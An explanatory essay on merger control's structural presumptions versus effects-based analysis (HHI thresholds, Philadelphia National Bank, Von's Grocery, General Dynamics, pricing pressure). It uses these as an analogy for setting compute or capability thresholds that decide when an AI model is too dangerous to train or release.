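# Deciding when an AI system is too dangerous: structural presumptions or case-by-case risk analysis

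## The choice between a line set in advance and a judgement on each case

Merger control is the part of competition law (called antitrust law in the US) that lets public authorities stop two companies from combining when the combination would harm customers, suppliers or workers. Governments and AI developers now face a similar decision about whether a particular AI model is too dangerous to train, use or release. In both fields, someone has to decide before the harm happens because the step is hard to undo. Two companies are hard to separate once they have combined their factories, staff and customer lists, and nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the files on the internet.

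Whoever decides has incomplete evidence, and the company under review holds most of it. Merging firms know their own prices, costs and plans far better than any official. In the United States, the parties to large mergers must file a notification form. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which review mergers, regard the half-century-old form as "insufficient". *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas has struck down its replacement. An AI developer likewise holds the model, the records of its training and most of the test results. Even the developer may not know enough. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says the most advanced models have capabilities that people cannot readily predict before development and may not discover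 immediately afterwards.

A regulator can fix a measurable line beforehand and act when a company crosses it, or gather all the evidence about a merger or an AI model and judge it as a whole. In antitrust the line is usually a market share. A court applies a structural presumption when it infers harm from market share before anyone has shown harm. The US Supreme Court adopted this presumption in 1963 in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. Effects-based analysis instead relies on evidence of a merger's likely effect on prices, output or innovation. For AI the line is a fixed trigger: an amount of computing, a tested capability or a company size. Crossing it brings duties or limits. The alternative is case-by-case risk assessment, which weighs one model's capabilities, safeguards, users and setting together.

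### Rules, standards and presumptions

A rule attaches a fixed legal result to a fact that anyone can check. Under a standard, the decision-maker works out what a general quality, such as reasonable care, requires in each case. A presumption also attaches a result to a checkable fact, but the affected party can show that the result would be wrong in their case.

California's traffic law contains all three. Section 22349 of the California Vehicle Code sets a rule that nobody may drive faster than 65 miles per hour on a highway unless a higher limit is posted. A radar reading is enough to show that a driver broke it, even if the road was dry and empty. The state's "basic speed law", which Los Angeles County Public Works quotes on its *Speed Limits* page, is a standard. It forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road, so a driver doing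 50 in thick fog can break it.

The presumption covers streets with lower limits, such as the 25 miles per hour that the California Vehicle Code (2007) sets for business and residence districts. Under section 22351, a speed above such a limit is unlawful unless the driver establishes "by competent evidence" that it was safe at that time and place. A speed below the limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves that it broke the basic speed law. The limit therefore determines who has the burden of proof, and sufficient evidence can overturn the presumption in either kind of case.

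These legal forms also divide the work differently between the lawmaker and the judge. To set a limit for a stretch of road, engineers survey the nearby buildings, the pedestrians and cyclists, past collisions, and the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay at or below. They do this once, and afterwards a police officer needs only a speed reading. Under the basic speed law, the officer and then the judge must weigh the conditions for each driver, who had to guess while driving what speed would be lawful. With a presumption, the engineers do most of the work in advance, and the judge weighs the conditions only when a driver brings evidence.

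*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards. Kaplow separated this difference in timing from the question of how detailed a law should be. A speed limit can be an elaborate rule, with different speeds for lorries, school hours and ice, and a standard can be very simple. People arguing about AI can easily overlook this distinction. If a threshold is too crude, that is a reason to draw a better one, but not by itself a reason to replace thresholds with case-by-case judgement.

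*From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies this distinction to AI. A regulator could require that AI systems be "safe and secure", or it could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. The paper treats these as points on a spectrum, and one law can combine them. For instance, a law can use a computing threshold to determine which developers it covers, then require those developers to make an open-ended assessment of each model.

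### Two burdens of proof

A presumption's effect in court depends on the burden of proof, a term lawyers have used for two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court considered who should win when the evidence is even. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had claimed benefits for black lung disease. Under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, the claimant won whenever the evidence was even. The administrative judge found each side's evidence equally probative and therefore decided for Ondecko on whether he had the disease and whether it had disabled him. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that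 the party who asks for an order must persuade, unless a statute provides otherwise. A claimant therefore loses when the evidence is even, so the result on the same medical evidence depended entirely on who carried the risk of doubt.

Ondecko's claim also involved a numerical presumption. If a miner had the disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the regulations presumed that the work had caused it, though the other side could rebut this. Market-share presumptions similarly use a countable fact in place of a direct answer to a causal question that is hard to resolve.

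How much of the burden a presumption shifts depends on the law that creates it. In federal civil cases, *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence by default requires the party facing the presumption only to produce evidence against it, and the burden of persuasion does not move. California's speed law appears to demand more, since the driver has to establish that the speed was safe.

Courts do not gather evidence themselves, so *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis, treats a burden of proof as a way to assign the task of presenting it. The party with that task loses if nobody presents any evidence. Likewise, if nobody has tested an AI model for some dangerous ability, the model goes ahead when the regulator has to show danger but is held back when the developer has to show safety.

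### Mergers and market shares

The Congressional Research Service (2024) defines a horizontal merger as a merger between competitors. The main American statute on mergers, section 7 of the Clayton Act (*15 U.S.C. § 18*), forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a ...". The important words are "may be". The Department of Justice's *Overview* of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which it issued jointly with the FTC, explains that the agencies assess the risk a merger presents and do not try to calculate its precise effects with certainty.

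Section 7 also requires the harm to fall in some "line of commerce" and some "section of the country". These phrases are the source of the relevant market, which is the group of products and the area within which sellers compete for the same customers. Two hospitals in one city may be in the same market, while a hospital a thousand miles away is not. The market has to be defined before anyone can calculate a seller's share of it.

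The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in the market. It is small when there are many small firms, and it reaches 10,000 when a single firm has everything. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Take a market of six firms in which the two smallest, E and F, propose to merge:

| Firm | Share before (%) | Squared | Share after (%) | Squared |
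|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 625 | 25 | 625 |
| B | 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| D | 15 | 225 | 15 | 225 |
| E | 10 | 100 | 20 (E and F together) | 400 |
| F | 10 | 100 | | |
| **HHI** | | **1,850** | | **2,050** |

The rise of 200 depends only on the merging firms' shares. Two firms with shares a and b contribute a² + b² to the index before they merge and (a + b)², which is a² + b² + 2ab, afterwards, so any merger raises the index by 2ab. Here that is 2 × 10 × 10 = 200.

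Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume harm when a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a market share above 30 per cent. E and F would have only 20 per cent between them, but their merger meets both HHI thresholds. They could still try to rebut the presumption, perhaps with evidence that they can challenge A only together.

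The same merger would not have triggered the presumption under the agencies' 2010 guidelines, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, required an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. The result depends just as much on how the agencies define the market, which requires judgement. Suppose they had defined it too narrowly, and the true market has twice the sales. E and F would then have 5 per cent each, their merger would add 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 points, and the presumption would no longer apply.

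The FTC confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. They describe how the agencies investigate and argue their cases but create no rights or obligations. If the agencies and the companies disagree, a court decides what section 7 requires.

### Models, computing and capabilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Developers train one by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers little by little until the model predicts the data well. Engineers measure the computing this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

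A compute threshold, a fixed trigger measured in training FLOP (floating-point operations), can be applied before a training run begins because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes, developers can estimate the figure in advance. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, both of which the developer chooses. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a six followed by 25 zeros.

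FLOP measure the computation used to train a model. Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out what the model can do. They might set it problems in virology or have it attack a practice computer network. They might also give two groups of novices the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. A capability threshold is a set level of ability, assessed with tests like these, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

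Developers use safeguards to keep a model's capabilities from doing harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who its users are and protect its files from theft. The same model can therefore be dangerous in one setting and tolerably safe in another, so lawmakers have to choose whether to consider safeguards when deciding if a model is too dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, covered models with certain dangerous capabilities even if their developers had added safeguards against misuse.

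A merger usually has one obvious decision point, the completion of the deal, while a model has at least three: training, internal use and public release. Before training, the only facts available are the planned inputs. Developers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until it exists, so a capability threshold comes too late to prevent training, though it can govern everything afterwards.

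By the time the developer's own staff start using the model, it can be evaluated, but the filters for outside users may not be in place. The main dangers at this stage are that someone steals the model or that it does damage inside the company's systems. Public release adds a large and varied group of users. The developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access if it offers the model only through its own servers, but not if it publishes the parameters.

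### What "too dangerous" can lead to

A finding that a model is too dangerous may lead to a duty to report it to the government, a demand for stronger safeguards, a delay or a ban. A mistaken finding does far more harm if it leads to a ban, which deprives everyone of any good the model would have done, than if it leads to a report, which wastes some staff time.

A trigger fit for one of these results may therefore be unfit for another. The compute threshold in the Biden order brought only reporting duties, and a rough line is easy to defend for that purpose. It would be a poor ground for a ban, which would stop models whose abilities nobody had examined. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that training compute is a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. A full assessment of a model's risks might justify prohibition, but it would not work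 as a trigger for reporting, because the regulator would need the report to make the assessment. Delay makes most sense when more testing could supply missing evidence. If the tests are complete and the results are bad, waiting adds little unless the developer uses the time to strengthen its safeguards.

California's speed laws already attach different consequences to different speeds. A driver who exceeds 65 miles per hour on an ordinary highway has broken the limit. If the driver exceeds 100, the California Vehicle Code says a court can impose a fine of up to 500 dollars on a first conviction and suspend the driver's licence for up to 30 days.

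Merger law also has a range of measures, from filing a notification, through changing the deal to remove the agencies' concerns, to a court order that blocks it. The HHI presumption belongs near the severe end, because the agencies presume that a merger past the thresholds is illegal. A numerical line is easier to accept there because the companies can rebut the presumption. The Department of Justice expects stronger rebuttal evidence the further a merger goes past the thresholds.

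## The case for presuming harm from market share

### Two banks in Philadelphia

The structural presumption comes from a dispute over the merger of two Philadelphia banks. Philadelphia National Bank and Girard were the second and third largest of the 42 commercial banks in the city and three surrounding counties, and their boards agreed to combine them. The merger needed approval from the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) records that the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Attorney General all advised that the merger would substantially lessen competition, but the Comptroller approved it. The government sued under section 7, lost in the district court and won in the U.S. Supreme Court.

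The merged bank would have had at least 30 per cent of commercial banking in the area, and the combined share of the two largest banks would have risen by roughly a third, from about 44 per cent to 59. From these figures the U.S. Supreme Court inferred that the merger was likely to reduce competition. It gave three reasons for not requiring more evidence. First, section 7 requires a prediction about how firms will compete, and the relevant economic data are "both complex and elusive". Second, to plan, companies need to know with some confidence whether a merger is lawful. Third, Congress had strengthened section 7 in 1950 because it feared a "rising tide of economic concentration", and too broad an economic inquiry could defeat that purpose.

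Under the resulting test, a court must stop a merger that gives one firm an "undue percentage share" of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that harm is unlikely. The 30 per cent figure is not in the statute. The Court based it partly on its earlier cases about exclusive contracts, which tie a shop to one supplier. It had ruled against such contracts when the supplier had 23 per cent of sales in one case and 40 per cent of the retail outlets in another. It thought mergers were more suspect than these contracts because they are more permanent. The Court declined to name the smallest share that would be dangerous.

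The banks' officers testified that competition was vigorous and would remain so, but the Court gave this testimony little weight because they offered no concrete reasons for it. Other witnesses said that unhappy customers could turn to 40 other banks. The Court replied that customers have some alternative in every market short of monopoly, and that the law would fail if it waited while 10, 20 or 30 more banks disappeared.

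The banks also argued that a larger lending limit would let them compete with New York banks for very large loans. The Court replied that this reasoning would allow all the commercial banks in Philadelphia to merge into one, since even that bank would be smaller than the largest in New York. It also refused to weigh lost competition against the business that a bigger bank might bring to the city, because Congress had already chosen to preserve competition.

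The Court might have allowed the merger on different facts. It noted that new competitors could not easily enter banking, which suggests that easy entry would have helped the banks. It distinguished their plan from a merger of two small firms trying to compete with the leaders of their own market, and from one that would bring adequate banking to a community that lacked it. It also left room for a merger needed to keep a bank solvent, but Philadelphia National and Girard were both healthy.

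### How a merger raises prices

The Court believed economists agreed that competition is likely to be strongest when there are many sellers and none has a significant market share, and it relied on that view. Even *Philadelphia National Bank: Bad Economics, Bad Law, Good Riddance*, an article hostile to the decision, accepts that the view was sound by the economics of the day. The Court did not explain how a merger would raise prices. Economists now point to coordination among the remaining sellers and the loss of competition between the two that merge.

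Sellers coordinate tacitly when, without any agreement, each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same. When this coordination breaks down, it is usually because a seller is tempted to undercut the others, and that temptation weakens as the number of sellers falls. Suppose n equal sellers share a monthly profit of 100 as long as they all keep the price high. A seller that undercuts the rest takes almost all of the 100 for one month, but then the others cut their prices too and nobody makes a profit.

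With six sellers, each had been earning about 17 a month, so a seller that undercuts the others gains about 83 once and loses about 17 in every later month. Its gain is gone after five months. With five sellers, it gains 80 and loses 20 a month, so the gain is gone after four months. With two sellers, it gains 50 and loses that in a single month. In general, with n sellers the gain lasts n − 1 months, so undercutting turns into a loss sooner when there are fewer sellers. Real sellers differ in size and cannot always see each other's prices, though it is easier to notice who has cut a price when there are few of them.

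The size of firms can matter as well as their number. The United States (1962) argued in its brief in the Philadelphia case that a dominant firm can become a price leader without a monopolist's power, because competitors thinking of cutting prices can see that its resources are much greater than theirs.

A merger can also raise prices even if the remaining sellers do not coordinate. Suppose two brands of coffee each sell 1,000 bags a week at 10 dollars and cost 6 dollars a bag to make. If the first brand raised its price to 11 dollars, it would lose 250 buyers and its weekly profit would fall from 4,000 dollars to 3,750, so an independent owner would not raise the price. But if 100 of those buyers switched to the second brand, a merged company that owned both would earn 4 dollars on each of them. That 400 dollars would more than cover the 250 dollars lost on the first brand, so the merged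 company would profit from raising the price.

Economists call this a unilateral effect, and they call the fraction of lost buyers who switch to the other brand (here 40 per cent) the diversion ratio. If departing buyers divide among the other sellers in proportion to size, the ratio can be calculated from market shares. When two firms each have 10 per cent of the market, one would pick up about 11 per cent of the buyers who leave the other (10 of the remaining 90 points). With 30 per cent each, it would pick up about 43 per cent (30 of 70). Buyers often don't follow this pattern, because two small brands can be each other's closest substitutes, while two large ones can appeal to different people. Market shares are therefore a weaker guide to unilateral effects than to coordination.

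### The current test and the courts

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023) presume harm when a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves either the HHI above 1,800 or the merged firm's share above 30 per cent. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, traces the 30 per cent figure to the Philadelphia case. The agencies appear not to have replaced these guidelines as of December 2026.

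In the six-firm market used earlier, the agencies would presume harm from any merger, because even a merger of the two smallest firms, E and F, would raise the HHI enough to trigger the presumption. The share test applies even in markets where the HHI is low. Suppose a firm with 28 per cent of the market buys one with 3 per cent, and 69 other firms have 1 per cent each. The HHI rises by 168 to only 1,030, but the agencies would still presume harm because the merged firm has 31 per cent.

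Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor, and Carl Shapiro, an economist, reviewed the case law in *Horizontal Mergers, Market Structure, and Burdens of Proof* (2018) and found the courts "quite receptive" to the thresholds in the agencies' guidelines as those thresholds changed between 1968 and 2010. In 2001, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington stopped a merger between Heinz and another maker of baby food. The deal would have left two firms dominating the market, one with 65 per cent and the other with more than 30, and those shares were enough to establish the presumption of harm. The court followed its earlier decision in *Baker Hughes*, requiring the companies only to produce evidence in reply and leaving the burden of persuasion with the government.

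The Supreme Court made its first important qualification to the presumption in *General Dynamics* (1974). The government had relied on past shares of coal sales, which overstated how strongly the companies could compete in future because they had depleted their reserves. Hovenkamp and Shapiro read the decision as a warning about how to measure shares, not as an attack on the presumption.

It is less certain how far judges will follow the 2023 guidelines. When the agencies issued them, the Congressional Research Service thought it unclear whether courts would treat market structure as important in its own right. Enforcers still rely on the presumption. The Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026), which announces a debate among antitrust lawyers and scholars, describes several states' challenge to Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. The states argued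 that the combined company would have roughly 27 per cent or more of important film distribution and cable television markets. Twenty-seven per cent is below the 30 per cent line, but in 1963 the Court did not decide how low a share could be and still be dangerous. The debate's organisers asked whether the presumption would survive if such a case reached the Supreme Court. This case will not answer that question, because the states have settled, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*.

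### Why move the burden

Hovenkamp and Shapiro begin their defence of the presumption with what the government can realistically prove. It usually has to challenge a merger before the companies combine, when nobody can observe the effects. They regard considerable uncertainty as normal about how much harm a merger will do and what form it will take. If the government had to prove a particular price increase in advance, it would often lose even when the merger was harmful. The presumption lets it begin with facts it can establish.

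Hovenkamp and Shapiro argue that market shares justify a presumption of harm because losing a significant competitor in a concentrated market is likely to increase market power, and because new firms often find such markets hard to enter. Early studies compared whole industries and found that concentrated ones had higher profits, but later economists showed that this relationship was statistically weak and unstable. Hovenkamp and Shapiro accept this criticism and rely instead on comparisons between markets within one industry, where prices tend to be higher when there are fewer sellers. They also cite studies of past mergers, and research on trade showing that prices fall when foreign rivals enter a domestic market.

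Critics object that a market can become concentrated because competition works, as the most efficient firms grow and the less efficient ones shrink or close. High shares and high margins may then be signs of success, and breaking up such firms would harm customers. Hovenkamp and Shapiro agree, but argue that this is a reason to presume harm from mergers. If a large share is the best single sign that a firm competes well, customers lose a great deal when two such firms stop competing with each other, and smaller rivals are unlikely to replace that competition soon. The argument is persuasive for mergers between leading firms. It is weaker for a merger between E and F, the smallest sellers in the six-firm market, which the presumption also covers.

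Moving the burden of proof to the merging companies also gives them more reason to produce what they know about their own costs and plans. They can reply that the market shares mislead, that new firms would enter if prices rose, or that the merger would cut costs enough to keep prices down. These rebuttals suggest another argument for moving the burden, which is that the companies are better informed. Hovenkamp and Shapiro do not make this argument and instead justify the move by uncertainty and economic evidence. The argument is weaker for entry, because the plans of possible entrants are in other companies' files.

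Market definition is a harder problem, and Hovenkamp and Shapiro call it "messy". They propose that judges check whether the shares change much when the market's boundaries move. If the shares change little, the presumption deserves more weight. Otherwise, judges should look for direct evidence, such as how often customers switch between the two companies.

They also hold that the government needs only one properly defined market. Markets are usually defined with the hypothetical monopoly test, which counts a group of products as a market if a cartel controlling all of them would raise prices significantly. Several overlapping groups can pass, including narrow ones. In the earlier example, E and F escaped the presumption when the market was twice as large, but on this view they would still face it if the smaller market also passed the test. This is consistent with section 7, which forbids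 harm in any line of commerce, but it lets the government choose the market in which the shares make the merger look worst.

Hovenkamp and Shapiro objected to one presumption that would have made the government's work easier. A 2017 Senate bill would have presumed harm from acquisitions worth more than $5 billion, even between companies that did not compete. They argued that a deal between non-competitors does not increase concentration in any market, and recommended limiting the provision to mergers of competitors.

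### Von's Grocery

Defenders of the presumption must account for *United States v. Von's Grocery Co.*, a 1966 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Von's, the third largest grocery chain in Los Angeles, had bought Shopping Bag, the sixth largest, in 1960. Together they had 7.5 per cent of the area's grocery sales. The district court found no reasonable probability of harm to competition, but the Supreme Court reversed. It relied on a series of acquisitions by the chains and on a fall in the number of single-shop owners from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Congress had amended the law in 1950 to keep "a large number of small competitors in business".

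Justice Potter Stewart objected in dissent that the majority had counted competitors without examining competition, and wrote that the only consistency he could find in the Court's decisions under section 7 was that "the Government always wins". Between 1953 and 1962, 173 new chains had appeared in Los Angeles and 119 had disappeared. The combined share of the two largest chains had fallen from 21 per cent to 14 in the decade to 1958. A government witness had tested which stores a shopper could reach within ten minutes' drive, and by that test slightly more than half of the two merging companies' stores did not compete with each other at all.

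Justice Byron White, who joined the majority, read the decision more narrowly and denied that it condemned every merger producing a 7.5 per cent share. In Los Angeles the eight largest firms had more than 40 per cent of sales and the number of sellers was falling. In those conditions, he would presume against a merger involving one of the leading firms unless there was "special proof to the contrary". To support its case, the government reported in its reply brief (United States, 1966) that the four largest firms in Los Angeles County had raised their share from 24.6 to 30.3 per cent between 1958 and 1963. Stewart's figures were for earlier years and fewer firms, so the two sets do not conflict. But the four firms' combined share was only about what the merged Philadelphia bank would have had alone.

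The presumption is easier to defend if we concede that the Court set the line far too low in this case. Von's and Shopping Bag had market shares of 4.7 and 4.2 per cent in 1958, so their merger would have raised the HHI by about 39 points (2 × 4.7 × 4.2), too little for the present guidelines to presume harm. Hovenkamp and Shapiro count the decision among the "high-water marks" of enforcement based on concentration. They defend the presumption as a way to protect customers and suppliers, and say it might not apply if the aim were to shield small firms from larger competitors. The Philadelphia decision also left room for evidence like Stewart's, since it allowed companies to show that competition would survive.

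## The case for judging each merger by its effects

### Coal that was already sold

Eight years after his dissent in *Von's Grocery*, Justice Stewart wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974), in which the government lost its challenge to one Midwestern coal producer's acquisition of another. By 1959 Material Service, which mined coal from deep shafts, had bought enough stock to control United Electric, which ran open-pit mines in Illinois and Kentucky. General Dynamics, a military contractor, then bought Material Service and became the country's fifth largest commercial coal producer. The government sued in 1967, relying mainly on production statistics. These showed that a few large companies produced a growing share of the region's coal and that the acquisition of United Electric added to the trend.

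In those statistics United Electric looked like a strong competitor, with output rising from 3.6 million tons in 1959 to 5.7 million in 1967. But large customers bought coal under long-term contracts, so the output of any one year mostly reflected deals made years before. To win new contracts, a company needs unmined coal that it has not already promised to anyone. United Electric had already mined or committed virtually all its proved reserves, and by the trial in 1970 it had closed several mines.

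By five votes to four, the Court upheld the trial judge's finding that the acquisition did not threaten competition. The majority accepted that the government's statistics might have been enough if there had been no other evidence, but United Electric's weak reserves made its past production a poor measure of how hard it could compete in future. The majority did not treat United Electric as a failing company, which can defend a merger by showing that it would otherwise go out of business, because United Electric could have carried on.

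The Court also accepted evidence from after the acquisition. Judges usually distrust such evidence because a company that expects a lawsuit can keep its prices down until the case is over, but a shortage of coal is much harder to fake. The majority did not decide what the relevant market was, although the trial judge had rejected the government's proposed markets and held that coal competed with oil, gas and nuclear power.

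Bohon wrote in *How to Win a Merger Case in the Supreme Court* that lawyers who defended mergers had been looking for such a victory for over twenty years. Critics of the presumption draw the general lesson that market shares record past competition, while section 7 concerns the future. But few companies can prove their future weakness as clearly as United Electric did. Engineers can survey a coal seam, but a company that says its products are ageing or its best staff are leaving is asking the court to trust a forecast.

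### Concentration that comes from efficiency

In 1963 the Court relied on research that Joe Bain had begun in the 1940s. Bain and his followers took the higher profits of concentrated industries as a sign that having few sellers led to high prices. The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, attacked this research. The economist Harold Demsetz proposed that the large firms might be more profitable because they were more efficient.

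Suppose ten sellers each have 10 per cent of a market, make a product for 8 dollars and sell it for 10. One of them cuts its production cost to 5 dollars and its price to 9, and grows to 40 per cent of the market. The others match the price and share the rest of the market equally. The HHI doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The average profit per sale rises from 2 dollars to 2.20, because the leader now earns 4 dollars and the others earn 1. A study in Bain's style would find that concentration and profits had risen together, even though every customer pays a dollar less.

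In 1973 Demsetz tested the two explanations against each other. If large firms were keeping prices high, small firms in the same industry should benefit too, since they sell at the same prices. He found that small firms' profits did not rise with concentration, which supports the efficiency explanation. This does not rule out the other explanation, because small firms in concentrated industries may also have had higher costs, which would have offset their gains from high prices.

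The objection applies better to firms that grow than to firms that merge. The seller in the example reached 40 per cent by charging less. If it had bought three competitors instead, it could have reached the same share without lowering anyone's costs. Critics reply that a merger can spread a better method, since the efficient firm may run the plants it buys at a cost of 5 dollars instead of 8. Whether it would, and whether customers would get any of the saving, depends on the deal. Regulators can't tell either from a 40 per cent share, so the critics want them to examine the effects of the deal directly.

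### Measuring the pressure to raise prices

An effects-based analysis of two competing brands usually starts with the diversion ratio between them. Economists estimate this ratio from surveys, purchase records, or lists of the bids each company lost and who won them, then combine it with the profit margin on the second brand.

In the earlier example, two brands of coffee sell for 10 dollars a bag and cost 6 dollars to make. If only 20 per cent of the buyers who leave the first brand switch to the second, a company that owns both earns 4 dollars from each buyer who switches. It therefore recovers an average of 80 cents for every sale the first brand loses through a price increase. That is 8 per cent of the price (20 per cent diversion times a 40 per cent margin). Economists call the result upward pricing pressure. It affects the company's decisions as if each bag of the first brand cost 80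 cents more to make, because selling that bag now reduces the company's profit on the other brand.

The simple multiplication works only when the prices are equal. If the second brand sold for 15 dollars with the same 40 per cent margin, it would earn 6 dollars from each buyer it gained. The pressure on the first brand would then be 1.20 dollars, or 12 per cent of its price.

This calculation does not require defining a market, and it can reveal harm that market shares do not show. For E and F, the smallest firms in the six-firm market, market shares alone imply a diversion ratio of about 11 per cent, so with a 40 per cent margin the pressure would be a little over 4 per cent. But if E and F make very similar products and half of E's departing customers would choose F, the pressure is 20 per cent.

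The next step is to look for anything that might offset the pressure to raise prices. Suppose the coffee merger cuts the cost of both brands by a dollar a bag. Each buyer the second brand gains is now worth 5 dollars, and 20 per cent of that is a dollar, the same as the saving on each bag. The two effects cancel out, so the company has no reason to change its prices. If the saving were smaller, it would raise them.

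New competitors can have a similar effect if they would arrive soon and sell enough to matter. Internal documents help check all these estimates. If the first brand's sales staff regularly offered discounts because of the second brand, customers probably see the two as close substitutes, even if an economist hired for the case finds little switching.

An agency that uses pricing pressure to choose cases still needs a threshold, although one based on a better measurement. Pricing pressure is positive for any two competitors with positive margins and some diversion between them, so every merger of competitors would look harmful until someone counted the savings. The agency therefore has to decide how much pressure is too much.

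### What a simulation adds

The 8 per cent figure measures an incentive and is not a prediction of the price after the merger. Once the company raises the price of one brand, its other brand gains customers and that brand's best price changes too. Competitors may also respond. Economists use merger simulation to estimate where prices will settle. They first choose an equation for how sales respond to prices and fit it to past data. They then work out what each seller's costs must be if its present prices are the most profitable. Finally, they put the two brands under one owner in the model and solve for the new prices.

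The predicted price increase can depend more on the choice of demand equation than on the data. This example assumes that the two coffee brands are alike and that other sellers keep their prices fixed. If each extra dollar on the price drives away the same number of buyers, the merged company's most profitable price for both brands is 10.50 dollars. If each 1 per cent increase drives away the same percentage of the remaining buyers, it is 12 dollars. The diversion ratio and the margin are the same in both calculations, but the predicted increase is 5 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second. Past sales may not show which equation is right, because they come mostly from prices near the present one. Each side also pays its own economists to choose the equation.

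Simulations also usually assume that sellers set prices independently and that their products stay the same, so they leave out tacit coordination and innovation. Economists can be more confident about whether a merger will raise prices than about how much, because the saving that would keep the coffee price at 10 dollars is a dollar a bag under either equation.

### Kaplow's case against defining markets

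In *Why (Ever) Define Markets?*, Louis Kaplow (2010), who also wrote the 1992 article on rules and standards, argues that courts should stop defining markets altogether. Courts define a market to calculate a firm's share of it, and they use that share to infer market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. Usually they can choose between a narrow market, where the share is high and overstates the firm's power, and a broad one, where the share is low and understates it. To know which share is less misleading, a court has to compare the power each implies with its best estimate of the firm's actual power, and once it has that estimate, it no longer needs the share.

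Defining the market can then make the decision worse. In Kaplow's example, the law should stop a merger that will raise prices by at least 5 per cent, and the best estimate is that this one will raise them by 10. The share in the narrow market implies an increase of 25 per cent, and the share in the broad market 1 per cent. The broad market is more accurate, because it is wrong by 9 points and the narrow one by 15. But a court that chose it would clear the merger, even though the best estimate is above the 5 per cent threshold. The court could instead choose whichever market gave the right legal result, but then it would have decided the case before defining the market.

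Gregory Werden, an antitrust economist, defended market definition. As Truth on the Market's *Greg Werden in Defense of Defining Markets* (2012) explains, courts care about market power only if it is durable, so they have to ask whether new products would bring prices down. Defining a market helps them work out which products would be close enough substitutes to do that. This does not fully answer Kaplow, who objected to drawing a boundary around substitutes and inferring power from the shares inside it, not to studying them. In *Market Definition Alchemy*, whose abstract Sokol posted online, he maintained that his critics had not succeeded.

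A defender of the presumption could reply that Kaplow asks too much of it. He compares market shares with the best estimate a court could make from all the evidence, whereas a presumption sorts mergers before anyone has gathered that evidence. Like a speed limit, it can be useful even if it is often less accurate than a full inquiry. This reply is strongest when every plausible market gives similar shares, which is when Hovenkamp and Shapiro would give the presumption most weight. When the two sides disagree about the market, they present much of the evidence on substitution that a direct estimate would need, so the presumption saves little work. Kaplow (2015), in *Market Definition, Market Power*, rejected market-share thresholds even as a rough first sort, calling them "incoherent as a matter of empirics and policy".

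### The presumption's current critics

Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, accepts that market structure can matter. But he thinks the presumption depends on a more specific claim, that a merger producing a market share above 30 per cent is more likely than not to create market power and harm consumers. In Competition on the Merits' *Antitrust Academy*, he writes that no evidence supports this claim and that the research the Court relied on in 1963 has been discredited. He cites recent work by Miller and colleagues, who found that margins rose as an industry became more concentrated, but largely because its firms had become more efficient.

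Hovenkamp and Shapiro's comparisons of markets within one industry answer part of this, since they do not depend on the studies that Demsetz criticised. But they do not show that the chance of harm exceeds one half at a 30 per cent share. Wright's test may also be too strict. He says that the presumption moves only the burden of production. If one merger in three above the line were harmful, a court could still reasonably ask the companies for evidence, as long as the government had to persuade it in the end. Wright could reply that companies rarely overcome the presumption in practice. In data he published with Judge Douglas Ginsburg in 2012, they had done so in only 17 of 106 cases.

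That figure shows how strong the presumption is in court but not how often it is wrong. The agencies choose which mergers to challenge and have every reason to choose those with the most damaging evidence. Some of the 89 other mergers might have been harmless, but the count does not show whether any were.

Wright also distinguishes the 30 per cent presumption, which comes from the Supreme Court, from the agencies' HHI thresholds, which do not have the force of law. He doubts that judges will accept the thresholds just because the agencies set them after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. If judges did reject the thresholds, it would help firms like E and F, whose merger meets only those thresholds. Wright says such cases are rare because the agencies seldom challenge a merger that leaves the new firm with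 a market share below 30 per cent.

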